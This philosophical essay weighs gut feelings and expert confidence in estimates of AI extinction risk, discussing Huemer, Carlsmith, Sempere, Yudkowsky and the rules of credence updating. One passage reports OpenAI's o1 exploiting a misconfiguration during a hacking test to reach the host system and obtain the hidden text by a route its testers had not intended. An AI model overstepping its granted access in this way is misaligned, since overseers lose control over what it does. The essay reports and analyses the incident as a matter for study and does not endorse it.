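Some people treat Yudkowsky's conviction as evidence in itself. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a blog post about the book of the same name, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson says that he failed to see as far ahead as Yudkowsky and his co-author did, and that the least he can do is revise his opinion. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues instead that Yudkowsky's arguments deserve attention but his confidence alone deserves little weight. One of his 2022 posts contained few substantial arguments and still had a large effect, apparently because readers tend to defer to him. Aaronson has a point, since someone who took AI seriously long before most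 people did has shown good judgment about something. But predicting that AI will become powerful is a different skill from predicting that it will kill everyone, and nobody has a track record of making the second kind of prediction.

### Huemer's discount for disaster predictions

Huemer, who developed phenomenal conservatism, was much less alarmed about AI than Yudkowsky, though we might expect him to sympathize with people who find doom obvious. He explained his view in a 2023 blog post, *How Much Should You Freak out About AI?*, after some of his readers urged him to take the danger more seriously. He argues that humans have a long and embarrassing history of false alarms, which reveals a strong, widespread bias towards predicting disaster. He says we should correct for this bias by discounting such predictions, including those we feel inclined to make ourselves.

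This is consistent with his principle. If disaster seems likely to someone, she has some justification for expecting it. Learning that people often have this feeling when no disaster follows gives her a partial undercutting defeater. Huemer doesn't say how much she should discount the feeling.

The record he appeals to is real. Neil Levy, in the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Dreaming of the End of the World* (2024), describes American cults that announced the date the world would end. When the day passed, many of the believers became more fervent. Levy adds that predictions of doom now also come from genuine experts.

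A perfect record of failed predictions is weaker evidence about human extinction than it seems, though, because nobody would be here to count a prediction that came true. Any surviving society will find that its past predictions of extinction were all wrong, however dangerous its situation is. The record is better evidence about smaller disasters, which people survive, and it may be fair to infer that we are too quick to predict large ones as well.

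Huemer also lists exaggerated predictions by AI researchers. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell said that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, and in 1965 Simon said that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. These predictions are hopeful, so they don't show a bias towards disaster. A computer did beat the world chess champion, but not until 1997, so the chess example may be a reason to doubt the predicted dates of a catastrophe more than the prediction that one will happen.

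Huemer concludes that the odds of our building an evil superintelligent computer are small. He gives no number, and he doesn't apply the test he recommends for predictions of disaster to his own sense that a catastrophe is improbable. Yet his post relies heavily on that sense. He finds it "very hard to see" how a computer would end up taking exactly the steps needed to kill everyone, and he says we would probably give a conscious machine benevolent desires and keep large advantages over it.

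Biases can also make people underestimate risk. People who have lived through only small floods tend to take those as the worst that can happen and build on flood plains. Humanity has never experienced its own extinction, so extinction may seem less likely to us than it is. Someone who corrects for the bias towards disaster but ignores the bias towards normality will end up with too low an estimate. A person who doesn't know which bias is stronger in her own case should distrust both feelings and rely more on arguments.

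Huemer relies mostly on arguments, and he admits their weaknesses. He argues, for example, that humans are far more intelligent than ants and have never tried to exterminate them. Yudkowsky also compares us with ants but draws the opposite conclusion. Huemer is right that ants as a whole have survived us, and Yudkowsky is right that we have destroyed a great many ant heaps. Ants survive because we have used only part of the land they live on and because they can live in our gardens, so to apply the comparison to ourselves, we would need to know how much of the world a superintelligent machine would use, and what for. Huemer also considers the objection that people torture and eat other species, and replies that we should not model a machine on the average human.

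### A missing knight and a literal desire

In two of his arguments, Huemer makes claims that we can now compare with events. The first is about whether a superintelligent machine *could* defeat us. He says that a genius locked in a cell will not get out, however much cleverer he is than the guards. The chess champion Magnus Carlsen would lose to the program AlphaZero almost every time. But Huemer says any chess player would agree that Carlsen would win every time if AlphaZero started without one of its knights, even if the program trained for another decade.

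Since then, a version of Leela Chess Zero trained to play without a knight has beaten grandmasters in fast games. People make more mistakes when short of time, so Carlsen might well still win a slow match, but "every time" now looks too strong.

Huemer argued that a program that starts a knight down would lose even if it played perfectly from then on. That is true against an opponent who also plays perfectly. Against a human, the program can do better by steering towards complicated positions and avoiding exchanges of pieces, because its opponent is then more likely to make mistakes. Chess players had good intuitions about how much a missing knight matters against opponents like themselves, but little experience of an opponent that had practised exploiting human mistakes. If the program's handicap were large enough, Carlsen would surely win every time. So Huemer's comparison leaves open how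 large our advantage over an AI system would be, and whether we would keep it.

His second claim is that the usual extinction scenarios depend on the AI having desires in the same sense that we do. He thinks current systems have none, because they only multiply and add numbers. Without desires, he says, a machine could still kill people by mistake, as a self-driving Uber did when it hit Elaine Herzberg in 2018. But a plan to exterminate humanity would have to counter everything we might do to survive, and he thinks a program is very unlikely to arrive at such a plan by mistake.

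His own chess example counts against this. AlphaZero finds a very narrow path through an enormous number of possible games and counters whatever its opponent tries, yet Huemer presumably doesn't think it wants to win in the way Carlsen does. One reader made a similar point in reply to the post, saying that Huemer seems to confuse consciousness with taking steps to achieve an objective. Huemer's argument works against the idea that an accident would look like a clever plan, but not against a system that training has made good at reaching objectives, if it ends up with a bad one.

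An incident from 2024 is more direct evidence. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its model o1 with puzzles in which the model had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden text. In one puzzle, a bug stopped the software from starting. According to OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), o1 searched the network and found a configuration mistake that let it reach the system running the puzzles. It used that access to start a new copy of the software that printed the text. Philosophers can still argue about whether o1 had desires in our sense, but it got round an obstacle in a way its testers hadn't intended.

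This falls far short of an attempt to exterminate anyone, and a sceptic could also see the incident as ordinary carelessness. Newport makes a similar argument about AI more generally in *Superintelligence Is a Fairy Tale but Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, where he blames reckless experiments by laboratories chasing superintelligence and thinks common-sense safety protocols would prevent such harm. Huemer could agree with him. He would have to give up the claim that complicated planning requires literal desires, but he could still hold that extinction is improbable and defend that view on other grounds.

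In a later post, *Is AI Over-Hyped?*, Huemer concluded that it was. Bentham's Bulldog replied in *Michael Huemer Is Wrong About AI Hype*. At the time, the length of the tasks that AI systems could reliably complete was doubling about every seven months, and the number of AI models people could run was growing about 25-fold each year. Bentham's Bulldog argued that even if these trends slowed considerably, AI would soon be able to do the work of most human researchers.

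Bentham's Bulldog is also sceptical of predictions of doom, but he and Huemer disagree about how much AI will change the world, so different evidence would defeat their convictions. If Huemer finds a catastrophe improbable partly because he expects AI to achieve less than people say, rapid progress should make him more worried. Bentham's Bulldog already expects rapid progress, so only evidence that very capable systems escape our control should move him much.

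### Carlsmith's unworried gut

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who worked for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, describes a different situation in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). When someone first mentioned the danger to him in 2013, he laughed and asked if it was like the film *I, Robot*. He later read the arguments and found them strong enough to take seriously, but the danger still didn't feel real. He pictured burning cities when he thought about nuclear war, but only tiny robots when he thought about AI. Late one night he asked a colleague how to imagine AI killing people, and the colleague said "whirling knives".

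Carlsmith says that his head was convinced but his gut was not. He believed in the danger but had no seeming to match, and he still felt that life would continue as normal. People who know that the two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion are equal are in a similar state, because one line still looks longer to them.

Carlsmith at first took the mismatch as a sign that the arguments might be wrong, because gut feelings can be more reliable than explicit reasoning. He still thinks they can be, but he came to give his own gut feelings about AI less weight, for three main reasons.

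The first happens to soldiers. A young man who signed up for the First World War might have agreed, if asked, that the trenches would be horrible and that some of his friends would die. He was still unprepared for it. Carlsmith quotes the researcher Katja Grace, who says that calling AI risk abstract is like calling the Second World War abstract in 1935, when it hadn't happened yet.

The second example is death. We all know we are going to die, but many people don't feel it until a doctor tells them they have a few months to live. If a healthy woman of thirty has no sense that she will ever die, this is hardly evidence that she won't, since she would feel the same either way.

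The third is Carlsmith's experience with language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. He expected them to improve quickly, and they did. Yet when he tried one of the newest, he was surprised, as if he had only then discovered that it was real. He had already used Siri, Apple's voice assistant, and it should have been easy to imagine a cleverer version.

These examples give him a good undercutting defeater for his calm, because he would probably have felt calm about an unfamiliar danger years ahead whether or not it was real. The same applies to Paul if his sense that catastrophe is absurd comes mainly from being unable to picture it.

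Some of Carlsmith's examples also count against alarm. He describes opening a paper in 2023 about 25 AI characters who organised a Valentine's Day party in a village like one in a computer game. He had been wondering whether we live in a simulation, and when he saw the picture of the village, he felt more inclined to believe that we do. But a year earlier he would have said that such a paper was very likely to appear, so he had learned almost nothing from it. A vivid demonstration can likewise make someone feel that AI is about to destroy us when she has learned nothing new from it. A woman who became frightened on the day she first talked to a chatbot should ask whether it did anything she hadn't expected.

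Carlsmith considers whether we should trust the fear we will feel when we see very capable machines up close. Someone with a phobia of flying knows that she will think a crash much more likely once she is on the plane, but she shouldn't raise her estimate now because of that. Still, he tends to trust his future self, who will know more, and people who have seen something at first hand. He says that a journalist may have the accurate number of casualties, but he trusts the soldier to know what a casualty is.

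This last comparison seems to support less than he wants. The soldier knows better than the journalist how bad a casualty is, but someone who wanted to know the chance of being killed should ask the journalist, who knows how many casualties there are. Similarly, the patient who has seen her scans has learned how soon she is likely to die. She has also begun to feel what dying means, but that feeling is not information about how likely it is. A person who starts to feel the danger of AI may have understood for the first time how terrible a catastrophe would be, and then mistaken this for a reason to think that one is more likely.

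### One per cent now, two per cent later

Carlsmith's calm also led him to break a rule of probability. Under this rule, your credence today should equal the average of the credences you might hold later, weighted by how likely you are to hold each.

You can still often predict which way your credence will move. Suppose you are 99% sure that a candidate won an election, and you are about to open a newspaper that will settle it. You should be 99% sure that your credence will rise to 100%. But there is also a 1% chance that it will fall to zero, so your expected credence after reading the newspaper is 99%, the same as it is now.

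It follows that you should never be more than 50% confident that your credence in something will later double. Suppose a woman gives AI catastrophe a credence of 1%, and thinks there is a 60% chance that she will be at 2% next year. Even if her credence would otherwise fall to zero, the average is 1.2%, so she should already be at 1.2% or higher. With a 50% chance of reaching 2%, the average can be exactly 1%. By the same reasoning, she should give at most a 10% chance to reaching 10%, and at most a 2% chance to reaching 50%.

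These limits apply to whether she will *ever* reach such a figure, as well as to where she will be on a given date. If she stops revising the first time she reaches 2%, her final estimate, averaged over all the ways things might go, must still be 1%, so she can't expect to reach 2% more than half the time.

The rule assumes that she will respond sensibly to evidence, so it doesn't cover the woman with the flying phobia.

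In a 2021 report, Carlsmith put the chance that people would build the relevant kind of advanced AI by 2070 at 65%, and the chance of an AI catastrophe by then at 5%. Together these imply a 5/65, or about 8%, chance of catastrophe if people did build it. When he imagined facing machines that were better than humans at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than an 8% chance would warrant. He soon more than doubled his 5% estimate. By the rule, he should have been less than 50% confident in 2021 that he would do so.

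He explains the mistake with a calculation. Suppose there is an 80% chance that some future AI model will be frighteningly clever. If you saw such a model, you would put the chance of catastrophe at 50%, and if the model turned out to be unimpressive, you would put it at 10%. Your credence now should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. But while the model is still far away, you may guess that seeing a clever one would raise your estimate only to 20%, which would make your credence now 18%. If the model then turns out to be as clever as you expected and you jump to 50%, your earlier credence was too low because you failed to imagine your own reaction.

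The rule tightly constrains sceptics. The philosopher David Thorstad put the chance of catastrophe at about one in five million, though he doubts that estimating the risk makes sense. Someone with that credence should think there is at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever seeing evidence that raises it to 0.2%. Paul could ask himself whether he would be astonished to be slightly worried in ten years. If he wouldn't, "absurd" overstates what he believes.

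The same limits apply to people who are nearly certain of catastrophe. Yudkowsky's 99.5% leaves 0.5% for survival, so he should think there is at most a 5% chance that his estimate will ever fall to 90%, and at most a 1% chance that it will ever fall to 50%. This makes the stability of his pessimism since 2022 less suspicious, because we would expect someone that sure to change his estimate little. But it also commits him to thinking that discoveries about how to control AI are unlikely to change his mind much. Anyone who doesn't accept that should lower their estimate now.

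Carlsmith also explains how someone can reasonably expect to become more worried for a while, even if she thinks things will probably turn out well. He borrows an example from Grace. You are in a boat on a river, and you think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, a sign a mile ahead will say so. If there is one, there is a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill you, so your credence that you will die is 8%. You should be 80% confident that you will pass the place where the sign would be, see nothing, and raise that credence to 10%, even though you should also expect to survive.

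Someone may think about AI in this way, expecting people to build machines as capable as humans within a few decades and giving a small chance of disaster if they do. She should worry more as the machines improve, and less if they turn out to be safe. So growing more worried as AI improves doesn't necessarily show bad reasoning. But in the example the credence rises only from 8% to 10%. If it rose to 50% when the sign failed to appear, there must have been a mistake, either then or earlier.

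One reader objected that nobody's gut follows the rules of probability, and that people can't consult their future selves, so only the reasons they have now matter. Carlsmith agrees with some of this. He imagines someone who demands to know the probability that the next president will be a potato, is told 1 in 10⁵⁰, and then complains when the answer is changed to 1 in 10⁴⁰. Nobody has a settled forecast of their own future opinions, so he doesn't want the rule to stop people from correcting a bad estimate. When he found that his 5% estimate was too low, he thought it best to say "oops" and change it, without first asking whether he had received enough evidence to justify the change.

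He also says that his degree of concern varies from day to day. Sometimes he can't see how things could go well, and sometimes the argument strikes him as oddly specific. Grace has suggested that this happens because a person can keep only part of the evidence in mind at once, and different parts come to mind on different days. If so, Carlsmith's feeling on any one day, calm or worried, is a response to only some of what he knows, and he can't infer from it what his credence should be given all his evidence.

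### Sempere's unease

The forecaster Nuño Sempere gives his gut feelings more credit in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*. He feels uneasy about very high estimates, such as an 80% chance of catastrophe by 2070. He wants to give weight to that uneasiness, perhaps more than to the reasons he offers for it, because trying to put a feeling into words may only produce rationalisations.

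One of Sempere's reasons is that a small, intelligent community has spent years producing arguments that AI is dangerous, and no community has put the same effort into arguments against it. People who hear the case and think the chance is less than one in a million usually go and work on something else. So when a fair-minded newcomer compares the arguments, one side will look stronger, even if the other would have looked just as strong after the same amount of work. Sempere's forecasting colleagues compare this with Christian apologists, who greatly outnumber the people who make a career of answering them. One colleague adds that this doesn't show the apologists are wrong, since defenders of evolution had similar resources against creationists and were right.

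Another reason is social. Sempere noticed pressure in his own circle to accept the standard replies to sceptics, and that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area, where many people worried about AI live, tend to become more worried. He thinks that separating people from their normal lives makes them more receptive to new ideas, true or false, and he saw some of this at a summer camp for teenagers that he took part in.

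Sempere's unease is mostly a feeling that something is wrong with an argument, and people get practice at judging arguments. The calm that Carlsmith learned to distrust was a feeling about the future, and no one has had practice at judging whether civilisations end. Sempere recalls that it took him a while to understand Thomas Aquinas's proofs of God's existence, and longer to see why they fail. He also mentions the economic case for a tax on the value of land, which many people find convincing but in which the economist David Friedman found a flaw. Someone who has several times felt that an argument was too neat, and then found the mistake, has learned from the kind of feedback that Kahneman and Klein require for skilled intuition.

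Still, strange conclusions can make us uneasy even when they are true. Someone told in 1900 that moving clocks run more slowly would have felt there must be a mistake somewhere. So Sempere needs to know how often arguments that gave him this feeling turned out to be sound, and he doesn't report keeping a count.

Huemer's unease about the argument for catastrophe doesn't lead him to dismiss the risk. He puts the chance of catastrophe at about 10%, and he regards estimates of 70% or 80% within our lifetimes as "probably just incorrect". Carlsmith, who decided to trust his gut less, raised his estimate from 5% to more than 10%. Unease about a long argument for catastrophe is a reason not to be nearly certain of its conclusion, but it doesn't make the conclusion false.

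Sempere's points about selection and social pressure also apply to people who doubt the danger. People who think building very capable AI is reckless are less likely to join a company that builds it, and those who come to think so after joining may leave. The people who remain will tend to find the work safe, and they will often hear that opinion from colleagues. An engineer at such a company who can't believe that her work could end in disaster has as much reason to ask where that feeling came from as someone who has just moved to the Bay Area and become terrified of AI.
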